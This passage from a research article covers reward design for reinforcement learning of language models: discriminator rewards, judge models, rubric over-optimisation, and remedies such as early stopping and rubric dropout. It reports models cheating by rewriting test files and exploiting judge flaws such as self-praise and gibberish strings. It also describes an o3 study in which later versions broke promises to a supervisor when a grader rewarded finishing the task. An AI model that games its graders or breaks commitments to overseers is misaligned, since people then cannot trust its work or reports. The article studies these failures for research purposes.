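The logarithm matters for long answers. If the policy gives each token of a 100-token answer a probability of 0.5, the probability of the whole answer is about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If better reasoning raises each token's probability to 0.55, the answer's probability is still only about 10⁻²⁶. The log-probability, however, rises from −69.3 to −59.8, which is a large enough difference to train on. The algorithm in these experiments subtracted an average from each reward but did not divide by the spread, so it could not magnify the tiny differences between raw probabilities.

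The researchers trained two 3-billion-parameter models. On mathematics problems with short answers, both rewards worked about as well as checking the answer, as long as the model gave its most likely answer instead of a random sample. They then tested the rewards on mathematical proofs and general instructions with long reference answers, and compared the results with supervised training, which teaches a model to predict the reference directly, without written reasoning. The table shows one model's results on proofs. Perplexity measures how badly the model predicts the reference, so lower is better.

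| Training | Perplexity | Tokens of reasoning, including formatting |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.62 | 474 |
| Probability reward | 3.62 | 470 |
| Log-probability reward | 3.04 | 9 |
| Supervised training | 3.04 | 5 |

The model learned nothing from the probability reward, and with the log-probability reward it only matched supervised training. It also almost stopped writing out its reasoning, so the method had in effect become a more complicated form of supervised training. Kwiatkowski and colleagues found that, before training, the model tended to predict the reference better when its reasoning was shorter, which may explain why training began to shorten the reasoning. When they penalised short reasoning, the model kept writing out its reasoning but predicted the reference less well.

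Longer training might change this. In earlier work, Tang and colleagues trained with a related reward for about ten times as long and eventually beat supervised training on long answers. Perplexity is also a narrow test, since it does not measure whether a reader would find the model's own answers better.

This reward treats the reference report as the intended goal. The formula does not include the policy's own report. If the policy's reasoning leads to an equally good supplier that was rejected in the reference report, the reference report becomes less likely and the reward falls. The same happens if the reasoning correctly accounts for price changes since specialists approved the reference report.

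### Training a discriminator on human work

A collection of good reports is a less rigid standard than a single report. A discriminator is a model that learns to distinguish human work from a policy's output, and the policy earns a reward when the discriminator classifies its output as human work. The two models train together, so the discriminator keeps learning to detect new patterns in the policy's output.

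Damani, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Right in the Right Way*, combine this with a check on the result:

reward = (1 if the output passes the check, otherwise 0) × P(human | output)

An ideal discriminator calculates the second factor as h ÷ (h + m), where h is how often a feature appears in human work and m is how often it appears in the policy's output. In the experiment with stories, about 10% of human stories had an ominous tone, as did more than half of the stories from a model trained without a discriminator. If tone were the only feature and the model's share were exactly 50%, an ominous story would get 0.1 ÷ 0.6, or 0.17, and any other story would get 0.9 ÷ 1.4, or 0.64. Training would then make ominous stories rarer until their share matched that in human work.

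The method did well on three tasks. In bug fixing, accuracy rose from 50% to 65%, and the changes stayed about as small as human programmers' fixes. Training with tests alone also improved accuracy, but the model tended to rewrite whole programs. In story writing, a judge model compared each story with one written by a human, and the share of the model's stories that won rose from 2% to 22%.

The third task was an arithmetic puzzle in which the model could cheat by rewriting the test file. The model trained with the discriminator cheated in about 1% of attempts, while the versions trained on the flawed test alone cheated in more than 96%. Although 10% of the example solutions also involved cheating, the discriminator could still penalise the model for cheating more often than the examples did.

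But without the check, the discriminator hardly improved accuracy. Damani and colleagues suggest that a model can learn from examples that human fixes are small, but not what makes them correct. Other designs may do better. Damani and colleagues cite one by Cai and Provilkov that replaces the check with a discriminator and performs strongly on reasoning tasks.

Someone also has to decide which similarities matter. When the discriminator read complete stories, it relied heavily on their length, and training became unstable. The researchers got better results by giving it summaries of features such as plot, style and tone. Choosing those features involves a small judgement about what makes a story good, which the method was supposed to learn from the examples.

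Rewarding work with a discriminator relies on good work looking like the human work in its collection. Report A already reads like a specialist's report, and a misread price can only be spotted by checking the price table. The method can also penalise improvement. If the policy learns to ask every supplier about spare capacity and no past report does so, the discriminator can use that question to identify the report as machine-made. Silver and Sutton hoped to escape this same limit on discovering better strategies.

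### Building tasks backwards

Another approach uses finished work to create new tasks that can be checked. Brown describes starting from a result known to be reachable and removing part of the path to it. A developer can delete one file from a completed program and keep the tests that the file has to pass. For search tasks, a model writes a question about a document, other models confirm that the document answers it, and the agent then has to find the document.

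Cursor built tasks like the first of these for a later version of Composer. Pulse 2.0's article on the release, *Cursor*, says that a model removed features from working software and Composer earned rewards when tests showed it had restored them. The company also reported new kinds of reward hacking, so a model can still exploit a task built backwards if the tests are weak.

Most documents come with no tests, but Lu, Acuna and colleagues (2026), in *Golden Goose*, found a way to make a check from the text itself:

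1. A language model picks out several important steps in a passage and hides them.
2. It writes plausible but wrong alternatives in a similar style.
3. The policy chooses which of nine options fills the gap.
4. A program gives a reward of 1 if the policy chose the original text, and 0 if not.

The researchers first considered letting the policy write the missing text, but models tended to ignore the gap and solve the whole problem from scratch. That version also needed a judge model. Multiple choice avoids both problems, although a random guess is right one time in nine.

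They produced more than 700,000 tasks in mathematics, programming and science. The new tasks helped most where existing ones had stopped being useful. When a 4-billion-parameter model continued training on its old tasks, its average score on 15 benchmarks fell by 0.79 percentage points, but with the new tasks added, it rose by 2.27 points. They also made about 180,000 cybersecurity tasks from ordinary web pages. Training on these for 100 steps raised the average score on three security benchmarks by 4.44 points.

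*From Unverifiable Domain Text to Cross-Lingual RLVR via Code-Switched Task Synthesis* (2026) uses a similar method but adds a program that rejects a task if the hidden text doesn't appear in the passage. This catches missing text that the model invented, but not errors in the source.

The check therefore counts the original author's answer as right and every other answer as wrong. This is reasonable for a cost calculation removed from an old supplier report, because the other figures in the report should determine the answer, but it is much less reasonable for the recommendation. If the author chose the competitor's subsidiary because nobody had looked up who owned it, the policy earns a reward for choosing it too and nothing for picking a better supplier from the list.

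Brown suggests that a simulator need not depend on old decisions, because its designer can choose the right answer in advance. A designer could invent five suppliers, give each a price, an owner and a true rate of late deliveries, and then reward the agent for finding the best one. The agent could try every supplier and would get a reliable score within minutes. But the designer has to decide how many late deliveries a cheaper box is worth before the simulator can score anything.

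## Is judging a piece of work easier than producing it?

People who want to train on rubrics expect a judge model to recognise a better supplier report than it could write itself. Its scores could then train a policy to write better reports than the judge can. If the judge lacks this ability, the policy stops improving once the judge can no longer tell which of two reports is better, and a better learning algorithm will not help.

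### Three kinds of task

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Wei sorts tasks by whether checking a solution takes less effort than producing one, about the same, or more. The supplier report contains all three kinds of task.

| Checking is | Wei's examples | Part of the supplier report |
|---|---|---|
| much easier | solving a sudoku; building a website like Instagram | finding the one clause in 60 pages of contracts that lets a supplier raise its prices |
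| about as hard | adding two 900-digit numbers; writing some data-processing programs | calculating each supplier's yearly cost |
| harder | writing an essay full of factual claims; proposing a diet of only bison and broccoli | stating that no other supplier is cheaper; recommending a supplier |

A reader who has the page number can confirm the clause in a minute. Checking a yearly cost mostly means calculating it again. Testing the diet takes years, though someone can propose it in seconds. The recommendation, which is what the manager wants, is also easier to make than to test.

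A task's place in the table also depends on which property is being checked. Anyone can see whether a website loads and shows photos, but finding out whether it leaks passwords may take a security expert weeks. Similarly, confirming that no second clause allows a price rise means reading all 60 pages.

### Why a simple judge can make reinforcement learning worthwhile

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025), in *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, make a more precise argument for the optimistic side. They start from a puzzle about two ways of training a policy on human comparisons. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy so that preferred answers become more likely relative to rejected ones. The other method first trains a reward model on the same comparisons, then uses it to score new answers from the policy. This second method usually produces better models, even though the reward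 model cannot contain information about people's preferences that was missing from the comparisons.

In theory, the two routes can lead to the same place. Any policy can double as a reward model if an answer's reward is the sum of the log-probabilities that the policy π gives its tokens:

r(answer) = Σ log π(token | prompt and text so far)

Swamy and colleagues prove that both routes produce the same policy if the reward model can represent the same set of rewards as the policies can and every stage of training finds the best solution.

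They explain the difference in practice by assuming that the rule for judging is simpler than the rule for writing, and that neural networks learn simple rules from fewer examples. Suppose the manager always prefers reports that quote a current price for every supplier. A reward model might learn that rule from a few dozen comparisons. DPO would have to use the same comparisons to learn how to find the prices and build the table. Reinforcement learning with a reward model can learn those steps through trial and error, and it only has to consider policies that are best under some simple rule.

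*All Roads Lead to Likelihood* experimented with small models that summarise text. GPT-4o compared their summaries with human-written ones, and the table shows how often it judged the small model's summary better. Both routes trained on the same comparisons with the same formula. In the longer route, the policy wrote 25 summaries of each text, the reward model ranked them, and the highest and lowest became a new training pair.

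| Training | 1.4-billion-parameter model | 2.8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Before learning from comparisons | 26.2% | 30.5% |
| DPO | 49.7% | 54.9% |
| DPO, two passes through the data | 52.2% | – |
| Reward model, from the same start as DPO | 56.1% | 60.8% |
| Reward model, after DPO | 59.3% | 59.4% |

In one experiment, judging summaries seemed easier than writing them. When a 6.9-billion-parameter policy wrote up to 25 summaries of a text, a reward model with 1.4 billion parameters chose among them about as well as one with 6.9 billion.

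The researchers then tried to remove the difference in difficulty between judging a summary and writing one. They first cut the summaries to two words, which makes writing almost as simple as judging. Adding a reward model after DPO raised the win rate only from 21.9% to 23.2%. They also tried scoring full summaries by how many words matched a hidden reference summary in the same order. A perfect judge would need the reference, and a model with the reference could copy it. Adding the reward model no longer helped. The score was 0.352, compared with 0.354 for DPO alone.

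These two tests are the best evidence for the explanation, because the benefit disappeared when the explanation predicted it would. The two-word test is less conclusive, since very short summaries leave every method less room to improve. The paper predicts a larger benefit on long tasks with many steps but does not test any.

A rule for judging work can also be simple in this sense but slow to apply. For example, a good diet is one that keeps people healthy, but checking that takes years. A reward model trained on people's guesses about diets would learn the guesses. An easily learned judge therefore helps only if the people making the comparisons could tell which answer was better.

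### When the judge has to redo the work

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Competence, Not Accuracy*, model a judge that has no reference answer and no quick way to check. It solves the question itself and approves any answer that matches its own. If the judge is right with probability c, there are k possible answers, and its mistakes fall evenly on the wrong ones, then

chance of ranking a right answer above a wrong one = ½ + (ck − 1) ÷ (2(k − 1))

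A result of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss. On research mathematics questions with five options, Claude Sonnet solved 26.7%, so the formula gives 0.54. It scored 0.49 as a judge. On factual questions with open answers, it solved 56.7%, so the formula gives 0.78, and it scored 0.74. The formula is meant as an upper limit, because a judge that shares the policy's mistakes does worse. One of the five comparisons exceeded the limit, though its measurements were less reliable.

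This is good evidence that, for tasks in the middle row of Wei's table, judging is no easier than solving. It doesn't apply to the top row, because the paper excludes cases where a judge has outside evidence or can easily check one step, such as checking a copied price against the price list.

Judging can also be easier than producing when the task is to recall a fact. Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, trained models on invented facts and found that the models could confirm a fact before they could state it. This advantage usually shrank as training continued. When the researchers replaced a fact with a new version, the models gave the new answer but still confirmed the old one too. A model judging from memory might therefore accept last year's price as well as this year's.

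Models can also be better at applying a standard than at writing one. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked models to judge individual programs and to write tests that would accept every correct program. The models judged programs fairly well, but their tests accepted only 19% to 42% of the correct ones, often because the models had invented requirements. When models reviewed lists of acceptable answers, they noticed a wrongly included item six to seven times as often as a missing one. These models answered without reasoning first, and reasoning closed the gap when a short rule defined the right answers. No short rule defines a good supplier report, so a judge might apply a rubric well without noticing that the rubric omits who owns the supplier.

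### A checker must handle whatever it receives

Critics of the claim that judging is easier think its familiar examples are a biased sample. For example, NP is a class of problems whose solutions a computer can check quickly, and most computer scientists believe that some of these problems are much harder to solve than to check. But this is weak evidence about judging in general, because NP includes only problems that are easy to check.

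In other cases, judging a piece of work can be harder than producing it. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, such as one that prints a single word, but no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it stops.

Defenders reply that nobody needs to judge every possible program. A manager can return a confusing report and ask for a clearer one, or require a link and page number for every price. This makes checking easier by giving the author more work. But authors don't always supply such evidence. *Autonomous Research Agents* found that of 24 automated research systems, 83% came with their code but only 38% with the random seeds or logs needed to reproduce a run.

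The critics' stronger point is that even reports that look easy to check can be hard to check. An author can stick to familiar methods, but a checker must handle whatever it receives, including work chosen to fool it. Reinforcement learning creates the same problem by making whatever the judge overrates more common. A more accurate judge should help. Wang (2026) found in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* that policies fooled accurate judges less deeply.

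The judge could also get help from another model. In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, the alignment researcher Jan Leike points out that people struggle to find every bug in a large program, but can more easily tell whether a bug that a model has flagged is real. The same would be true of the misread price table. But confirming one fault does not show that there are no others, so the judge still depends on how thoroughly the model searches for faults.

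Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether a critic helps a weaker model judge a stronger model's answers, using programming problems and visual puzzles with known answers. The judge read the stronger model's defence of its answer, with or without a critic's assessment. In three of five pairings of models, the critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points out of 100, depending on the pairing and the prompt, mostly because the judge accepted fewer wrong answers. In the other two, it made no clear difference. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong answers and the judge checked its objections instead of summarising them. Five pairings are too few to establish this as a general rule.

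### Checking only the most doubtful claim

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RLAC*, let an outside tool decide whether the critic is right. They trained models to write short biographies as follows:

1. The policy writes several biographies of the same person.
2. A critic model reads each one and names a claim that it expects to be false.
3. A tool checks that claim against Wikipedia.
4. If the claim is false, the critic earns 1 and the policy earns 0. If it is true, the rewards are reversed.
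5. Both models learn from the results.

The method relies on the fact that a biography is entirely correct only if its most doubtful claim is correct. If a supplier report contains 40 claims and one is false, checking one claim at random has a 1 in 40 chance of finding the error. A critic that has learned where errors usually occur can find it more often with the same number of checks.

The table shows results for eight-sentence biographies by an 8-billion-parameter model.

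| Reward | Correct claims | False claims | Share correct | Tool checks in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Check every claim | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Check the critic's choice | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

The critic's method used less than a fifth as many checks as the method that checks every claim, and its biographies contained slightly fewer errors. They also contained slightly fewer correct claims, but scoring by the share of claims that are correct does not penalise this.

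In programming, the critic proposed test cases. Starting from one base model, the method averaged 53.2 on a set of benchmarks, compared with 52.3 for training with all the available tests. It ran 192,000 tests instead of 7.86 million, but much of that reduction came from training on 2,000 problems instead of about 22,000. It ran about 96 tests per problem instead of 357.

The method depends on both the tool and the critic. With a 4-billion-parameter model, replacing the tool's verdicts with random ones reduced the share of correct claims to 0.607, below the untrained model's 0.619. When the researchers stopped the critic from learning, the share reached 0.825, slightly higher than the full method's 0.817. But the policy achieved this by writing less, with 17.8 correct claims per biography instead of 21.6.

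For the supplier report, such a tool could catch a misread price or a comparison the agent never made. It could not determine whether a cheaper box is worth an extra late delivery, or whether the argument is persuasive, because no outside source contains the answer. The biography version also cannot detect omissions, because its critic can only point to claims in the text. A critic could check whether the report covers ownership, as the programming critic does when it tests a case the program doesn't handle, but it would have to identify ownership as important.

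The reward also gives 0 for any false claim the critic finds, whether the error is a wrong phone number or the wrong supplier. Among reports that pass, it does not distinguish adequate ones from excellent ones. Wu and colleagues expect the method to extend to stories, but they tested it on biographies, medical questions and code.

### How to test a particular judge

Most studies of judge models measure how well the models agree with experts on ordinary work. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 research ideas. The average correlation between experts was 0.57, and GPT-6 Astra's correlation with the experts was 0.59. But GPT-6 Astra had also generated the ideas, so the result does not show whether it can judge ideas that are better than its own.

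*User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026) had a judge model compare two responses by a smaller model, one written with a user's feedback and one without. The judge was 15.5 percentage points less accurate on requests where it would have needed the feedback to improve the response itself. This suggests that judging gets harder when producing does, but those requests may also have been harder for people to judge.

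An experiment on the supplier report could separate these explanations:

1. The judge model writes its best reports, and specialists rank them alongside reports by people and stronger models, without knowing who wrote which.
2. The researchers keep the reports that rank above the judge's best, and pair them up. Leaving out the judge's own reports also prevents it from favouring them.
3. The judge and a second group of specialists choose the better report in each pair.
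4. The researchers compare how often the judge agrees with a specialist with how often two specialists agree, and repeat this for ordinary reports.

If the judge matches the specialists on both sets, it can recognise work that is better than its own. If its agreement with them falls towards 50% on the better reports while the specialists still agree with one another, its scores limit how far training can go. With 100 pairs, an agreement rate near 60% has a standard error of about 5 percentage points, so an experiment of that size could detect only a large drop. The researchers would also need to repeat the experiment with reports from a policy trained against the judge, since it is most likely to misjudge those.

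The test works only if the specialists agree often enough to provide a standard. In *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), two experts comparing AI-written research reports chose the same one only 58% of the time, barely better than chance. Purchasing specialists might agree no more often unless the company first told them how much it would pay to avoid a late delivery.

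## What happens when a model is trained hard against an imperfect judge?

A judge model's scores become less reliable as training changes the reports it reads, however well the judge does in such a test. Training against those scores improves the reports at first, but after a certain point the reports get worse while the scores keep rising.

### The over-optimisation curve

Most researchers can't afford enough human grading to track true quality throughout training. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model's scores as the measure of true quality. The large model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and smaller reward models learned from those labels. The researchers then trained policies against a small model and scored the policies' answers with the large one, without using those scores in training. The small model's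 score kept rising, but the large model's score rose and then fell.

Gao and colleagues plotted the true score against the policy's distance from its starting point, which they defined as

d = √KL(trained policy ‖ starting policy)

The KL divergence measures how far the trained policy has moved from the starting policy. For each answer sampled from the trained policy, we calculate how many times likelier it is than it was under the starting policy, then average the logarithms of these ratios. If the answers are typically 1,600 times likelier than before, the divergence is log 1,600, or about 7.4, and d, its square root, is about 2.7.

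In reinforcement learning, the true score followed the formula

gain in true quality = d(α − β log d)

α sets how quickly quality improves at first, and β sets how strongly the reward model's errors reduce it as the policy moves away from its starting point. Larger reward models had a lower β and about the same α. The table uses α = 1, with β = 0.5 for one judge and β = 0.4 for a somewhat better one.

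| Distance d | Gain with β = 0.5 | Gain with β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2.7 | 1.36 (peak) | 1.63 |
| 4.5 | 1.12 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 7.4 | 0 | 1.48 |
| 12.2 | −3.05 | 0 |

With the better judge, quality peaks at a distance of 4.5 instead of 2.7, and the peak is about a third higher, but quality still falls afterwards. Under this formula, quality always returns to its starting level at about 2.7 times the distance of the peak, whatever the values of α and β.

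Gao and colleagues attribute most of the decline to answers unlike any that the reward model was trained on. For example, if longer answers were usually better in its training data, the reward model will keep favouring length after the answers have become too long. In their runs, a penalty for drifting from the starting policy, like the one in GRPO, made the policy stop closer to where it started, but did not change the quality of its answers at any given distance. They warn that this result may depend on their settings.

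The models in that experiment are now old, but the pattern has held up. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula fits methods such as DPO, which train no separate reward model. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, calculated how much it helps to give the reward model more data. In a simplified mathematical model, they prove that the largest possible gain grows roughly as

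√min(log M, K)

where M is the number of comparisons the reward model learned from and K is the KL divergence the policy may reach. Their experiments with recent models fit this closely. If K is large enough not to matter, going from 1,000 comparisons to a million doubles log M and raises the possible gain by only 41%. Doubling the gain would take a trillion comparisons.

Both experiments used a large model's scores as the truth. In practice, the answers people prefer when labelling may not match what they want, and Gao and colleagues note that their curve omits this second kind of error. Rubrics are open to both kinds of error, because a judge can misread a rubric and the rubric can be incomplete.

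### When the judge misreads the rubric

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI, including Gunjal, studied these two failures separately (2026). They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 12,500 medical prompts and, in other runs, on about 19,800 science prompts. Each prompt had its own rubric, and the reward was the weighted share of criteria that a judge marked as met. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) marked the same answers against the same rubrics, but its scores were not used in training.

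On answers the model wrote before this training, the weak judge agreed with the panel on about 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on about 92% in both subjects. Every 25 training steps, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just started to credit and calculated what share of them, by weight, the whole panel rejected. If a judge newly credits ten equally weighted criteria and all three panel models reject four of them, the share is 40%.

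| Training judge | Wrong new credit in medicine | Wrong new credit in science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

By the end of the medical run, most of the new credit the weak judge gave was mistaken, although it had judged 83% of all criteria correctly at the start. The share of mistaken credit would have risen somewhat even if the judge had stayed equally accurate, because mistakes make up more of the new credit once the policy runs out of real improvements. But the weak judge's score also kept rising while the panel's score levelled off, so its later gains did not reflect real progress.

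The researchers also tested the medical models on HealthBench, the benchmark with criteria written by physicians. With the weak judge, the score rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450. With the strong judge, it reached 31.9% at step 350 and stayed close to that. The weak judge therefore did only modest damage, since the model kept about four-fifths of its gain.

Policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters wrote better answers than the small policy, but the share of their new credit that was wrong also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

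The wrong credits fell into three groups of similar size:

- **Partly met criteria (36%).** A criterion asks for each supplier's price and delivery time, and the judge accepts a report that gives only prices.
- **Unstated content (35%).** A criterion asks why the report rejects a supplier, and the judge infers a reason that the report never gives.
- **Loose matches (29%).** A criterion asks for the clause that permits a price rise, and the judge accepts a general remark about contract terms.

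The weak judge made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions by type. This suggests that stronger judges make fewer errors, but of the same kinds.

### When the rubric leaves something out

A judge can apply a rubric correctly and still reward worse answers. To test for this, Mahmoud and colleagues compared answers from the medical model trained with the strong judge to answers from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

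The panel also rated the answers from 1 to 7 without the rubric.

| Quality | Original model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The rubric weights may explain this. Criteria for including something, such as a fact, a warning or a heading, carried 90.2% of the weight, while criteria for avoiding errors and other faults carried 8.6%. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, and the share of avoidance criteria they met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. Multiplied by the weights, these changes are a gain of about 13.4 points and a loss of less than 0.2, so doing worse on the avoidance criteria barely lowered the reward.

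Mahmoud and colleagues think this imbalance is hard to avoid because it is difficult to list in advance everything that could go wrong. Gunjal and colleagues suggested the same about pitfalls. The supplier report's rubric would have the same imbalance. It could easily ask for prices, delivery times and contract terms, and the policy could meet more of those criteria by adding paragraphs.

The medical answers grew from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. Among answers to the same prompt, those that met more of the inclusion criteria tended to contain more false claims, but not a higher proportion of false claims. Length alone can produce this result. If 5% of claims are wrong, an answer with 20 claims contains one error on average, and an answer with 60 contains three.

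The 78.4% figure needs some caution because the judges were told to pay special attention to factual correctness and to rate a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. These instructions nearly describe how the trained model's answers differed from the original's, and judges with other instructions might have minded the length less. The panel's agreement with medical and science experts was within the range of agreement between experts, but the researchers checked this only on single criteria, and no people compared whole answers. Each setting also had only one training run. The researchers did not retrain the model with different weights, so they showed that the imbalance and the decline occurred together, not that one caused the other.

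The loss was smaller on HealthBench prompts, where the overall rating fell from 4.64 to 4.41. The model had trained on the unbalanced rubrics in both cases and only the test questions differed, so the smaller loss does not show that balanced rubrics help, even though HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to things to avoid.

The model's HealthBench score rose from 21% to 31% over the same training. A model's score on a rubric-based benchmark can therefore rise while judges without the rubrics rate its answers as worse. This weakens the best evidence for rubric rewards, since the 12-point gain that Gunjal and colleagues reported was also measured on HealthBench.

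### Judges with a known flaw

In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly what is wrong with a judge or when the policy starts to exploit it. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) deliberately introduces a known flaw. In the paper's CHERRL test environment, an ordinary judge scores each answer, and a second judge adds 0.5 if the answer contains a chosen feature. The researchers can then track the ordinary score separately from the bonus.

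The experiments tested four features on two kinds of task, and a 4-billion-parameter policy learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight settings. In the other two, the feature may have been too rare for the policy to discover. The table also gives an odds ratio from the first 60 steps, where a value below 1 means that the feature was less common in good answers than in bad ones.

| Feature that earned the bonus | Task | Odds ratio | Step at which exploitation began |
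|---|---|---|---|
| Phrases of blessing | medical | 1.02 | 68 |
| Particular words | medical | 0.91 | 91 |
| Self-praise | medical | 0.57 | 460 |
| Particular words | following instructions | 1.09 | 116 |
| A set format | following instructions | 0.86 | 301 |
| Self-praise | following instructions | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy found a feature sooner when it was more common in good answers. Wang, Hao and colleagues suggest that training reinforces such a feature along with the good work around it. The pattern is tentative, with only three cases per task, but it fits what happened with length in the medical answers. If it holds, the flaws a policy finds first are hard to notice, because rewarding them initially looks like rewarding quality.

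Exploiting the flaw also made the policy worse at the task. On an instruction-following test, the untrained model scored 31.7%, and training with the ordinary judge raised this to 33.3%. The three models that exploited a bonus scored between 23.7% and 27.3%. On HealthBench, the untrained model scored 42.8%, the model trained with the ordinary judge scored 47.4%, and the exploiting models scored between 36.1% and 44.4%.

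A real judge can have much stranger flaws than overrating answers that praise themselves. In the interview where he complained about learning from one final score, Karpathy described a model trained on mathematics problems with a language model as its judge. The reward suddenly jumped to its maximum because the judge gave full marks to answers that began sensibly and then turned into a meaningless string of repeated letters. Developers can train the judge to give that string zero, but Karpathy expects that other such strings would still get full marks from the new judge.

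Karpathy also said that training against such a judge might work for 10 or 20 steps but not for hundreds. This now looks too pessimistic for judges with rubrics, because the medical model trained with the strong judge kept improving on HealthBench for about 350 steps. His broader point still holds, because a large model has far more possible inputs than anyone can check.

### Models that follow the grader

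The policies in these experiments learned habits that one judge happened to overrate. A policy could also learn a more general habit of working out what its grader rewards and doing that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this tendency in four saved versions of OpenAI's o3, all from one reinforcement learning run that aimed to increase capability and included no safety training.

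The researchers trained two copies of each version on invented documents, such as news articles and company style guides. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred single quotation marks in code and OpenAI's leadership preferred double ones. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. If each copy uses the style its documents attribute to the grader, its choice must depend on the grader's supposed preference.

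Across 14 coding tests, later model versions sided with the grader more often, whether the documents put the grader in conflict with leadership, users or European law. Choices between leadership, users and European law changed comparatively little, so the models had not simply become more responsive to everything in the documents.

Another test, of honesty, made the model promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool and then choose between keeping its word and completing the task. In each case, the documents said that OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite of what the grader would reward.

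| Version | Promises broken if the grader rewards finishing the task | Promises broken if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version broke fewer promises than the early one when its documents said that honesty would be rewarded. Its honesty had come to depend more on the grader, rather than declining in every situation.

The evidence comes from a single run, and on two of the four main coding tests the increase was smaller and less certain. The study does not show that flawed grading caused the change, since following the grader earns a high reward even when the grader is right. But if the tendency carries over to judges of reports, replacing a flawed judge will not remove it, because the policy would respond to the new judge's preferences instead. Gao and colleagues had warned that their curve might not hold once models could actively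 manipulate a reward model, which the models of 2022 were too weak to do.

### What each remedy fixes

A stronger judge mainly reduces misreading. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it cut wrong credits by a factor of about seven and also reduced the harm from incomplete rubrics. When a judge without the rubric compared each trained model with the original, overall quality fell by 0.95 points instead of 2.26 in medicine, and by 0.31 instead of 1.65 in science. But a stronger judge cannot supply criteria the rubric leaves out, and even the best model trained with one, the science model, won only 37.6% of its comparisons with the original.

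Stopping early is cheaper, provided that someone can tell when to stop. The weak judge's own score is no help, because it was still rising at the end of training. Mahmoud and colleagues found a signal that needs no outside judge:

1. Put the rubric in the policy's prompt and have it write ten answers to each of 300 questions.
2. Calculate how likely the policy is to write those answers with the rubric in the prompt, and how likely without it.
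3. Average the difference. It shrinks as the policy learns to do unprompted what it would do if it could see the rubric.
4. Stop training when the difference stops shrinking.

In every run, this signal peaked within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. With the weak judge and three sizes of policy, stopping at the signal's peak left the panel's score at most 0.13 percentage points below its best, while following the judge's score to the end left it 0.45 to 1.81 points below. The method addresses only misreading. A policy that learns an incomplete rubric more thoroughly will also shrink the difference, so the method would let training continue.

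Reading the training logs is another way to find the stopping point. Wang, Hao and colleagues built an agent that compares early and late answers and looks for a growing shortcut. Without access to the hidden scores, it located the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average in the six CHERRL runs. Two simpler monitors, which examined each step separately, missed the start in three of the six runs.

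Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, tried to reduce the reward from shortcuts. At each training step, their method ignores a random share of the rubric's criteria. It ignores the same criteria for every attempt at a prompt so that GRPO can still compare the attempts. A tidy summary that satisfies "well organised" then earns nothing for doing so on the steps that leave that criterion out. The researchers trained with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, they checked progress on other prompts, which had their own rubrics, using a stronger judge that costs 20 times as much.

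| 8-billion-parameter model | Best score from the stronger judge | Average score over steps 400 to 600 |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine, full rubric | 31.2% | 28.2% |
| Medicine, about half the criteria ignored | 31.5% | 30.1% |
| Science, full rubric | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| Science, about half the criteria ignored | 69.8% | 57.4% |

In science, dropout improved the later average by 7 points, but that average was still 12 points below dropout's peak. Dropout is more useful to a team that cannot tell when performance has peaked, because a team that can would do better to stop at the peak, even with the full rubric, than to keep training with dropout.

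Dropout, which ignores criteria at random, also addresses misread criteria but cannot add missing ones. In the later part of the science run, the share of criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. Ignoring too many criteria creates new gaps. When dropout ignored about 60% of the medical criteria, the later average fell slightly below that of ordinary training.

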